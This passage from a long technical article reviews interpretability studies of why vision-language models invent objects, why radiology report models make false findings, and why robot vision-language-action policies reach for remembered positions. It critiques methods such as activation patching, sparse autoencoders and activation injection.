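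The two names are also a problem because every correct answer in this comparison is "No" and every wrong one is "Yes". A component that makes "Yes" more likely on any question would be counted as part of the hallucination pathway, even if it had nothing to do with refrigerators.

### Fewer invented objects, and fewer real ones

The strongest evidence in the study comes from an intervention that adds no noise. Liu and colleagues multiplied only the output of each hallucination component by 0.25 or 0.5, then asked new questions. False "Yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, while accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

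The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so accuracy is the average of the share of present objects that the model finds and the share of absent objects that it correctly rejects. Before the intervention, Llama rejected $100 - 18.4 = 81.6\%$ of absent objects and had an accuracy of 84.8%, so it found $2 \times 84.8 - 81.6 = 88.0\%$ of the present ones.

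| Model | Components scaled down | False "Yes" (%) | Accuracy (%) | Present objects found (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 85 → 78 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 10 of 30 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 82 → 80 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 88 → 74 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 92 → 78 |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 92 → 85 |

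Llama invented 76% fewer objects, but the share of real objects it recognised fell by about 14 percentage points. All five models missed about one more real object for each invented object they avoided, as must happen when false "Yes" answers fall and accuracy stays the same. Liu and colleagues rejected one setting of a rival method on InternVL3-8B as over-correcting towards "no", because it found only 78% of the real objects in their tuning questions. Their own method leaves that model finding about the same share.

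LLaVA's 40% cut is also small in absolute terms, from 5.0% to 3.0%, or from ten false answers to six if 200 questions were about absent objects. Three of the accuracies in the table, 84.6%, 86.4% and 88.4%, are impossible with the 400 held-out questions that the paper describes. All three are possible with 500 questions, the total when the 100 tuning questions are included.

The choice of components mattered. When the researchers scaled down the same number of randomly chosen components in three of the models, false "Yes" answers became slightly more common, by up to 7.2 points in Llama. When they switched off the grounding components entirely, accuracy fell to 50% or 51% in all five models. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the two pathways carry different information and are not opposite ends of a single bias towards "Yes". But a group of components that pushes every answer towards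 "Yes" would pass both controls. A fairer comparison would be the unaltered model with a fixed amount subtracted from its "Yes" logit, enough to produce equally few false "Yes" answers. If the model with scaled-down components identified more of the real objects than that, the scaling would be doing something more specific than making the model less likely to answer "Yes".

Liu and colleagues applied the same components and factors to a second benchmark, AMBER, without further tuning. On questions about relations between objects, false answers fell by 36% to 47% in three of the five models and by 6% in LLaVA, but rose by one percentage point in InternVL3-14B. On questions about attributes, such as colour, they fell by 23% in Llama and 17% in InternVL3-8B and barely changed in the rest. The correct answer to all these questions is "No", so a general reluctance to say "Yes" should reduce false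 answers of both kinds. The uneven results suggest a more specific effect, though the models may instead have been surer of their wrong answers about attributes, so that the same push toward "No" changed fewer of them.

### Reading the layers before the last one

The logit lens doesn't alter the network at all. A model normally applies its output step, a matrix $W_U$ that converts activations into scores for every word, only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it earlier, to the activations $h^{(l)}$ after layer $l$:

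$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, h^{(l)}\big)$$

The result roughly shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Liu and colleagues used it to check their labels. In four of the five models, layers with grounding components moved $\Delta$ towards the right answer when the model was correct and away from it when the model was wrong. In Llama, these layers did the opposite in both cases. The check avoids noise, but it is circular in the same way, because if a model ends up wrong, its layers must have pushed it towards the wrong answer at some point.

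The lens can also decode visual tokens. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B by having it describe 500 photographs. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image peaks, that attention was about as strong for invented objects as for real ones. This counts against the common explanation that the model invents objects because it pays too little attention to the image.

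The most attended tokens differed in content. When the model wrote "suitcase" about a real suitcase, the lens decoded the most attended visual tokens into fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When the model wrote "cell phone" and there was none, the most attended tokens covered a blurry patch on the ground, and the lens did not decode them into anything like a phone.

Wang and colleagues then masked the most attended patches and had the model describe the image again. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared, so the model had probably misread something in those patches, such as a round, ceramic-looking shape that it called a "bowl". For the other third, the model's attention moved to a different region and it still named the object. It wrote "microwave" about a kitchen without one, for example, which fits a habit learned from kitchens that had microwaves. Some of these may instead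 be misreadings, since a photograph with two ambiguous shapes would still contain one after masking.

This division is more useful than "hallucination" because the two groups need different fixes. Masking the misread patch removes a false bowl but not the microwave. For cases like the microwave, the researchers strengthen the influence of the attended visual tokens on the output. Decoding these tokens with the lens often correctly identifies real objects, even though the model writes something else.

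Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, examined individual attention heads in the same model. They ranked heads by how much their attention to the image dropped around words for invented objects, switched off the top-ranked ones to see which changed the probability of those words, and kept 32. An average over all heads can hide such drops, so their ranking doesn't contradict the finding that overall attention is equal. Intervening only on these heads lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 37.0% to 23.0% on 400 new photographs. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%.

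### Splitting activations into features

Tracing an invented object to a whole component, such as the MLP in layer 20, explains little about what went wrong. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that MLP handles refrigerators, grammar and much else. Single neurons are smaller but often respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For an activation $x$, it computes

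$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

where TopK keeps the largest $k$ values and sets the others to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one feature.

For example, an SAE might have to rebuild the activation $(1.2,\ 1.6)$ from three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The first two features together can rebuild it, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, and the third can rebuild it alone, with strength 2. If only one feature may be active, the SAE will learn to use the third. Researchers hope that features which rebuild activations in such small numbers also correspond to recognisable things, such as "hand" or "chest tube".

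An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder has the same form, but researchers train it to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP does. If researchers replace the MLP in every layer with a transcoder, they can follow features from one layer to the next.

An attribution graph is a map of those connections for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens. To draw the edges, the software holds the attention weights and the other non-linear parts of the network fixed at their values for that prompt. What remains is linear, so each node's input is a sum of separate contributions:

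$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the target $t$ responds to it. If a "hand" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 into a "five" feature, it contributes 2. If two other features contribute 1 and −0.5, the "five" feature receives 2.5 in total.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) built such graphs for Gemma-3-4B, the general model related to MedGemma. Given a photograph of a hand with six fingers, the model completed "The number of fingers in the image is" with "5". The graph contained a path from the visual tokens to this output through a feature that combines the look of a hand with the number five. It contained no feature for six objects, although the model does have features for groups of three. The model scored "6"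 no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1.

The model appears to have recognised a hand and produced the usual number without counting. The researchers can't tell whether the image encoder failed to pass on the sixth finger or the language model didn't use that information. They tested a different circuit, in a prompt about the planet Mars, by suppressing the features for Mars's appearance and activating those for Earth, which changed the output to Earth. For the fingers, they describe only the traced graph, so the path to "5" remains a well-supported hypothesis.

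The researchers acknowledge several limitations, including that they studied only one model. Human experts had to work out what each feature represents and group the features into a readable circuit, which makes it hard to evaluate the method on many cases. Processing the features for one graph took about 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Many visual features were near-duplicates, and the maps meant to show which part of the image a feature responds to were often hard to read. All of the interventions ran on a version of the network with transcoders in place of its MLPs, which only approximates the original.

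Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether invented answers have differently shaped graphs in the same model. They collected 50 correct and 100 invented answers, with GPT-5 as the judge, and described each graph by five numbers, such as how many layers its paths cross. A simple classifier using only these numbers separated the two groups with a score of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing in their test. The differences between the groups were tiny. The strongest feature accounted for 5.3% of the total activation in invented answers and 5.0% in correct ones. The classifier's score might help someone choose which answers to check, but it doesn't identify a cause.

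Of 40,960 features, only four responded to a single token. About half responded to between 21 and 100 different tokens, and 45 responded to every token in the collection. A single token is too strict a standard, since a feature for dogs should respond to "puppy" as well as "dog". But a feature that responds to everything is hard to name, and a graph is hard to read when its nodes lack clear names.

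### Features in models that write X-ray reports

This kind of tracing would be useful in radiology, where an engineer who suspects that a chest drain caused a false "effusion" would want to check whether a "drain" feature contributed to the word. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations of the model's middle layer.

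To name the features, the researchers gave GPT-4o text that strongly activated each one and text that didn't, and asked for a description. They then tested how well each description predicted the feature's activity on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, where chance is 0.5, and 46% scored below chance. High-scoring descriptions include "chest tube placement or removal" and "pleural effusions". The researchers did not give GPT-4o the X-rays because they doubted that it could interpret them, so a feature that responds to something visible on the film but rarely mentioned in the text would probably get a poor description.

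They also steered the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, to test whether the feature has the effect its name suggests. Sometimes it did, as when strengthening the effusion feature turned a report of no effusion into one of a small left effusion. More often, the report changed in other ways. Even the best feature made the intended change and no others in only 11.3% of reports. Strengthening a feature for telephone notifications added a collapsed lung and a second effusion to one report.

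Bouzid and colleagues did not trace any of MAIRA-2's own errors to a feature. Someone could test for such a link by collecting X-rays on which the model wrongly reports an effusion, checking whether the chest-tube feature is active, and switching it off to see whether the effusion disappears from the report. Because steering often changed other findings, they would also need to switch off unrelated features as a control.

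Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, came closer by starting from the errors. They studied three report-writing models and used an automatic grader, GREEN, to count each report's false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. For each layer they examined, they picked about 500 features whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then set each feature to zero, had the model regenerate 100 reports, and recounted the errors.

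In one layer of RadVLM, the main model, zeroing a feature reduced false findings for 100 of the 500 features and increased them for 368. For 80 features, zeroing reduced false findings but increased missed ones. As with Liu and colleagues' components, zeroing these features seems to have made the model less likely to report findings in general.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then suppressed the harmful features and amplified the helpful ones while the model wrote reports for 3,314 new X-rays. RadVLM's average GREEN score rose from 27.7 to 28.8. Missed findings fell by 654, but false findings rose by 1,112, about one more for every three reports, and total errors rose by 635. The average still rose because a recovered finding raises the score more than a false one lowers it. On X-rays from a second collection, the same settings reduced total errors by 713.

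One of the amplified features is active on repeated phrases late in a report, and two others are active on stock phrases about normal films. The researchers conclude that much of the increase in errors is templated repetition rather than random invention. A radiologist reading the report would still have to rule out the extra findings.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also compared the kinds of error that the features influence in each pair of the three models. The overlap was 65% to 75% for the helpful features but only 41% to 58% for the harmful ones, so a list of suspect features from one hospital's model would be a poor guide to another's. The evidence links features to types of error across many reports, but it doesn't yet explain why a particular patient's report describes an effusion that isn't there.

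### Unnatural states, spare parts and training

Liu and colleagues used noisy tokens in their corrupt runs that no photograph would give a model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the type of corruption can change which components seem to matter, and they had tentative evidence that some types push models into states they never normally reach. They recommend replacing a word with a comparable one rather than adding noise. For the refrigerator, the equivalent would be to swap in a photograph of a similar kitchen that does contain one. Noise removes everything about the picture, so a component that restores the right answer may only have restored the information that this is a kitchen. A swap between two kitchens would show which components carry information about the refrigerator.

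Interventions that use SAEs can also produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with those produced by three popular intervention methods, including one based on SAEs. All three moved the activations away from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ from one another. A model that changes its answer after such an intervention may be reacting to the unnatural activations, as with the black rectangles on X-rays. Intervening on random components partly controls for this. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues reduce the distortion by adding only the difference that their edit makes, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the network.

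Liu and colleagues also add their noise after the image encoder has finished, so their search can't find a fault in the encoder. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) patched the encoders of three models, replacing activations from a corrupted image with those from the intact one. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring the first MLP's activations repaired most of the damage from blur. In Ovis2-4B, many components each helped a little, and in InternVL3-2B the repair was spread thinly across components. Because the results differed between models, an engineer would have to repeat the search for each one.

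To test whether any one part is responsible, Liu and colleagues restored whole pathways at once and compared the result with the sum of the individual effects. The joint effect averaged only 32% of the sum and never exceeded 69%. At that average, ten components that each restored 1 point of $\Delta$ alone would together restore about 3. The components carry largely the same information, so adding up their individual effects would exaggerate the group's contribution.

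Removing a component can understate its importance. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes backup components in language models, which take over part of a task when the usual component is disabled. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, switching off a component that adds 1.0 to the score for "Yes" would seem to lower the score by only 0.3. The same component can therefore look essential when an engineer restores it and nearly irrelevant when an engineer removes it. In practice, the results can also be irregular. In LLaVA, scaling down the three or five strongest hallucination components raised the rate of false "Yes" answers from 5.0% to 6.5%, scaling down ten lowered it to 3.0%, and scaling down all thirty lowered it to 1.5% but reduced accuracy by nine points.

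The guide also warns that patching results hold only for the kind of prompt that researchers tested. Liu and colleagues found their components using yes/no questions about objects that tend to appear together. Those components might matter less when the model describes the kitchen in its own words.

Even a perfect list of components would not explain why the model has them. In Duphily's terms, the components are close to the direct cause, and the root cause would be whatever in training made them lean towards "Yes". Liu and colleagues suspect training because the two pathways appear in similar places in models of different designs. However, they compared only finished models, and their test failed to find a difference in placement, which does not show that there is none. They also suspect that the models learned which objects usually occur together. Training two copies of a model could test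 this, with one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on a set in which kitchens without refrigerators are as common as kitchens with them. If the models invent refrigerators because of the photographs, the second copy should invent fewer and still find the real ones.

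## A robot arm that reaches for where the object used to be

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). One of them, fine-tuned on demonstrations, puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command. When researchers move the basket five centimetres to the left, the arm drops the soup off the table. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) start from this case in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* and consider two rival explanations.

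The policy may follow the instruction, find the soup and the basket in the picture and steer the arm to them. The drop would then be a smaller error, such as a misjudged distance. Or the policy may have learned a single movement to a fixed place and replay it whenever the scene looks familiar. Both kinds of policy would succeed on demonstrations in which the basket hardly moves, so we can't use those demonstrations to distinguish them.

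The replay explanation seems to fit this case better, but a plain replay would have released the soup only five centimetres from the right spot, normally still above the table. Grant and colleagues use the drop as an illustration and test the general question on other tasks.

### Putting one task's activations into another

They mainly study π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Like the Alpamayo driving models, it pairs a vision-language model with an action expert, which turns random numbers into movements in ten steps. The expert has 18 layers and produces the next 50 movements at once, using one token for each.

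Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tabletop tasks. The ten tasks in the Goal group all take place in the same scene. The other groups vary the objects, their positions or the length of the task.

Grant and colleagues let the policy complete task A and store the expert's activations at every time step. They then start task B, which has its own scene and instruction, and replace the expert's activations with the stored ones as the arm moves. They call this activation injection, which is activation patching applied to a whole episode.

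Suppose task A is to put the soup in the basket, and the soup is in a different place in task B. If the stored activations encode the goal of putting the soup in the basket, the arm should go to the soup's new position. If they encode a movement to fixed coordinates, it should go to where the soup was in task A.

In 1,968 injected episodes, π0.5 followed task A's movement 99.6% of the time and completed task B in only 2.6%. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy's movements are tied to coordinates.

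### What the override rate counts

The 99.6% is an override rate. At each time step $t$, Grant and colleagues compare the movement of the injected arm, $a_t^{\text{inj}}$, with the movements from ordinary runs of tasks A and B:

$$\Delta_t = \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{A}\big) - \cos\big(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^{B}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive $\Delta_t$ means that the arm moved more like task A. When the difference is 0.05 or less in either direction, they treat the step as a tie and leave it out:

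$$\mathrm{OR} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big]$$

Suppose 30 of an episode's 100 steps clearly resemble task A, 10 clearly resemble task B and 60 are ties. The override rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, although only 30% of the steps clearly resemble task A.

Ties occur in 0.3% of steps in π0.5 but 60.0% in X-VLA, another of the five VLAs in the study. The table gives the rates with and without ties. For two models, the rate without ties also uses a different measure, the velocity of the arm's tip.

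| Model | Override rate without ties (%) | Rate with ties (%) | Measure behind the rate with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | direction of the action |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | direction of the action |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 | velocity of the arm's tip |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | one verdict per episode |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | velocity of the arm's tip |

Including ties lowers X-VLA's rate to 39.5% even with the same measure. GR00T's fall from 57.0% to 6.7% must come mostly from the change of measure, because only 5.6% of its steps are ties. GR00T's rate varies by task group, from 85.6% on Goal to 33.3% on the long tasks.

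SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two experiments. Injecting into its action expert, as with π0.5, gave 78.6%, and injecting into its vision-language model gave 25.6%. In SmolVLA, the software overwrote only what each MLP adds to the activations, whereas in π0.5 it overwrote everything a layer passes on. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two networks are interleaved, but the weaker intervention could explain some of it.

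A high rate also does not guarantee that the arm copied the movement. In one experiment on π0.5, the researchers injected the stored steps in random order and the rate was still between 70% and 83%, so they also compared the shapes of whole paths. The injected path was closer to task A's in 90.7% of episodes on Goal, but in only 45.8% on the long tasks, where injection often cut the episode short.

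Random activations of the same size gave a rate of 45.5% over 200 episodes, which is about chance. So the content of the stored activations matters, and the arm isn't just falling back on a familiar movement after a disturbance.

### The scene could not have changed the result

For π0.5, Grant and colleagues inject at layers 16 and 17, which are the last two. Everything the expert has computed from the new scene passes through those layers, and the software overwrites all of it. In each of the ten steps, the expert therefore produces the same correction as it did in task A. The corrections add up to task A's final movement $a_A$ minus the random numbers $\varepsilon_A$ it started from, so the result is

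$$a_{\text{final}} = \varepsilon_B + (a_A - \varepsilon_A)$$

where $\varepsilon_B$ are the random numbers for the new run. If the two sets of random numbers are the same, the arm gets exactly the movement from task A, whatever the cameras show. Grant and colleagues give this formula themselves and confirmed the exact match in simulation.

Even a policy that searched carefully for the soup in every image would fail this test, because the injection replaces the result of the search. The experiment shows that the last layers hold a finished movement, but not how the policy arrived at it. A further experiment, with policies fine-tuned on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations, has the same limitation. All three policies followed the injected task in 54 of 54 episodes, as would be expected after any amount of training.

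The physical experiment has the same limitation. π0.5, fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations of seven tasks for a UR10e industrial arm, succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. When activations from a block-stacking task were injected, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a plush toy in a bowl. When the two tasks were swapped, the arm reached for the toy in all 26 trials, and 18 counted as following the injected task. The other eight went wrong after the arm failed to grasp the toy.

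They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and released there. Its gripper closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. The physical trials reused the random numbers from the recording because new ones had weakened the effect. According to the formula, the arm was therefore receiving the recorded commands, so replaying those commands from a log would also have scored 50 out of 50.

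In the control, with no injection and the ordinary instruction, the arm reached for the moved object. Grant and colleagues conclude that the locking to coordinates is a property of the injected movement. This is evidence that the policy does not normally work by pure replay.

### A familiar movement that follows the object

Other results show that ordinary policies do fail when the layout changes. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with moved objects, π0.5's success fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. On one long task, it failed from all 25 starting layouts in one block of consecutive seeds (the numbers that fix the layout), but succeeded from 23 of 25 in one neighbouring block and 20 of 25 in the other. These results show that π0.5 is sensitive to position, but they don't explain why.

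In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined what the arm does when it fails. They made targeted changes to the scene or the instruction, did 381 runs of π0.5 without altering its activations, and labelled each run by what the arm did. In 69% of runs, the arm carried out the original task's movement, the movement of another task from training, or a mix. In 27%, it met or nearly met the changed requirement, and in 4% it moved without any recognisable plan. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and agreed well with the first.

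The runs with moved objects distinguish between the explanations. When the researchers shifted the target object by 10 cm, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects, the arm often went to the named object's old place and picked up whatever was there. In all nine runs where they swapped two objects and also shifted the one now in the old place, the arm followed the shifted object instead of the one named in the instruction.

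A policy that replayed fixed coordinates would have missed the shifted object, and one that looked for the named object would have found it after the swap. Chen and colleagues propose instead that the instruction selects a familiar kind of movement, which the policy then adjusts using the camera images. For the soup, the arm would make a learned movement towards the usual area and use vision to correct the last part. These corrections could easily fail outside the range of positions in the demonstrations, though Chen and colleagues did not test the soup case.

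They also injected activations at an earlier point, where the vision-language model hands its results to the action expert. The expert still has to compute a movement, so this intervention does not fix the outcome in advance. The arm ended nearer to the object of the injected task in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 controls. It never completed the injected task, possibly because the injected activations included an outdated picture of the scene. The result supports the claim that the vision-language model influences which object the arm heads for.

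### Empty and altered instructions

If a policy recognises the task from the scene alone, it should still succeed without an instruction. Grant and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction empty. The table shows success rates in percent on two groups of tasks.

| Model | Object group, instruction given | Object group, empty | Goal group, instruction given | Goal group, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
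| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

When the instruction is empty, nearly all success disappears in the Goal group, where the same scene could belong to any of ten tasks. In the Object group, the scene reveals the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs the instruction. But SmolVLA fell from 89.2% to 0% on the Object group, so an ambiguous scene doesn't explain its dependence on the instruction. These models were never trained on empty instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

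When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. When the researchers changed the object's name in the instruction but kept the scene the same, the arm's final position did not change reliably. They infer that π0.5 needs an object name to start moving but doesn't use the name to decide where to go.

That is too strong for the Goal group. Its ten scenes are the same, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction, and π0.5 chooses correctly more than nine times out of ten. In Chen and colleagues' account, which fits both facts, the policy uses the instruction to choose among the movements it learned in training, and when a new name matches none of them, it still makes one of those movements.

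Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers where an instruction's wording affects the model's predicted action. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations in five ways: swapping in a synonym, swapping in a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that was not in the scene, and removing the instruction. They then restored activations from the original instruction, one layer of the action expert at a time, and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards or away from the demonstrated action.

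Reversing the directions in an instruction had some of the largest effects, in the early layers of both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an absent object had little effect on either model. π0.5 reacted more to changed verbs, and GR00T to changed nouns. The results for directions come from few tasks, since at most four of the ten instructions contain a word such as "left", "bottom" or "back".

Patching every layer is slow, so the researchers mostly used an estimate known as attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the two sets of activations by a gradient:

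$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx \big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} \mathcal{M}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the prediction error and $\ell$ is the layer. Like any gradient method, the estimate is accurate only for small changes. When Wulff and Cangelosi compared it with full patching on selected layers, the correlation was 0.946 for GR00T and 0.089 for π0.5. In some π0.5 layers, the estimate for reversed directions was near zero or slightly positive where patching showed a clearly negative effect. An engineer who used only the estimate on π0.5 could pick the wrong layer.

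Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how much a change alters the geometry of a layer's activations by comparing which inputs the layer treats as similar before and after. In GR00T, reversing a direction had a large effect on the movement but barely changed the geometry.

This can happen when a small difference lies in a direction that later layers amplify. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1). The two are almost identical, but if a later layer multiplies the second number by 50, its output changes from 5 to −5. A geometric measure can therefore miss a change that affects how the arm moves.

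The study used recorded demonstrations, and no arm moved. Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the prediction with the original demonstration, so a model that correctly went right after "left" became "right" would have a large error, as would a confused one. Their results show that the wording affects the model's predictions, but not that the model interprets the wording correctly.

### Why averaging the tokens ruins the policy

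Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the five VLAs to find readable features. Such features are hard to trust unless the policy still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. For π0.5, reconstructing each of the 50 action tokens separately lowered average success from 89.9% to 81.3%. Averaging the tokens before reconstruction lowered it to 3.3%, even though the SAE reproduced more than 95% of the variation in the activations it was trained on.

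Averaging removes the order of the movements. Suppose three tokens stand for lowering the arm by 1 cm, holding still while the gripper closes, and lifting it by 1 cm. Their vertical movements are −1, 0 and 1 cm, which average 0. If the software writes that average back to all three tokens, the arm neither goes down nor comes up. The reconstruction can still be almost perfect because the software reconstructs only the average.

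| Model | Ordinary success (%) | SAE on each token (%) | SAE on averaged tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

Averaging improved X-VLA's performance and barely affected SmolVLA's and GR00T's, so their action tokens may carry much the same information at this stage. The method of writing back also matters. If the software adds only an edit's change to the original activations, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did with X-ray reports, the averaged SAE no longer ruins the performance of OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate rose from 0% to 73.3% in one comparison. The original activations still contain the order of the movements. Grant and colleagues have no such result for π0.5.

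Deleting a single feature usually either had no effect or sharply reduced the success rate. In π0.5, 54% of deletions had no effect, but in most layers of the action expert at least 40% cut the success rate by half or more. These results don't give an engineer a ranking of which features are most likely to have caused a failure. Some features that the researchers had matched to a concept also affected movement in general.

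### Making the arm slower without changing its target

Häon and colleagues changed the movements of a simulated arm using "fast" and "slow" neurons. Each neuron had a readable meaning, but in the speed tests they set 10 or 20 at once. They also tried the method on a real arm, after fine-tuning a relative of π0.5 on 75 demonstrations of lifting a toy to different heights and 120 of moving one at different speeds, with instructions that never mentioned height or speed.

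Activating the "low" group gave the lowest lifts in ten trials, and the "slow" group gave the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups had about the same effect as no intervention. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than activating neurons. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the movements of the unaltered policy while the software recorded what the altered versions would have done, so the arm never made a complete slow run.

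These edits change how the arm moves, but the soup case concerns where it goes. Grant and colleagues argue that editing one feature can't show whether the arm is reaching for an object or for a location, because the two always occur together in training. A feature for "basket" and a feature for "the place where the basket stands" would be active in the same demonstrations.

### A warning that the task will fail

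An engineer might also want a warning before the robot fails. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether the activations of OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters, contain one. They ran ten long LIBERO tasks 50 times each in simulation, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. A simple classifier then predicted the outcome from SAE features averaged over the last 40 steps.

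On 95 held-out runs, it scored 0.81, where chance is 0.5. Using the raw activations instead gave 0.80, so the SAE lost little. Some of the 0.81 comes from late steps, when almost every run still going is a failure.

Rogers and colleagues also tested whether the warning comes in time. They restored saved simulator states and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment after which practically none of these continuations succeed. Before that point, the classifier scored 0.71 (uncertainty range 0.62 to 0.79).

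The 0.71 needs a baseline because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. OpenVLA put the book in its compartment in 80% of runs but got both moka pots (stovetop coffee makers) onto the stove in only 12%. A predictor that used only each task's usual success rate would score about 0.70 over the 500 runs, calculated from the rates in the paper. The 0.71 comes from a smaller, selected set of runs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the early signal could come from task difficulty, which an engineer already knows. Testing the classifier within each task would settle this.

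The choice of threshold decides how useful the alarm is.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm (%) | Failures flagged before the point of no return (%) | Median warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 88 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 55 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 33 | 70 |

At the middle setting, 100 runs with OpenVLA's success rate would give about 13 false alarms and 27 useful ones, and about 22 failures would get no timely warning.

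The study's interpretable results concern single features. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and the feature often rises when the gripper stays near a moka pot without lifting it. For three other failure features, the top runs all come from one task. If that task is the moka pots, as the descriptions of two of these features suggest, about 26 of any 30 runs would fail anyway, so 29 failures are weaker evidence than they seem.

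A VLM described what the robot was doing when each feature rose, and another test checked the descriptions on new clips. They scored 0.76 on average, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features. Feature 480 also rises when the arm holds a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning depends on the task. Rogers and colleagues call these features markers of success or failure rather than causes.

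A marker shows the engineer when and where to look. "The gripper has stalled at the moka pot" describes the start of the failure but does not explain the stall. The arm could have misjudged the position of the handle or followed a movement learned for the other pot. Switching off feature 480 would test whether it contributes to the stall or only accompanies it, but Rogers and colleagues do not report doing so.

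Their method of restoring saved states would allow a better test of the cause. An engineer could restore the state saved at the alarm, move the pot to its usual position in the demonstrations and let the policy continue. If the policy succeeded much more often than it did from the unaltered state, the pot's position would be part of the cause.

### Repairs and real arms

If Chen and colleagues' explanation is right, changing the demonstrations may help. When one instruction always goes with one layout, a policy that uses only the instruction to choose a movement fits the data as well as one that also uses the scene. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. When the share of the original data used rose from 25% to 100%, success on swapped objects stayed at least 34 points below success on the usual layouts.

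They therefore added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement, and trained on each pair together:

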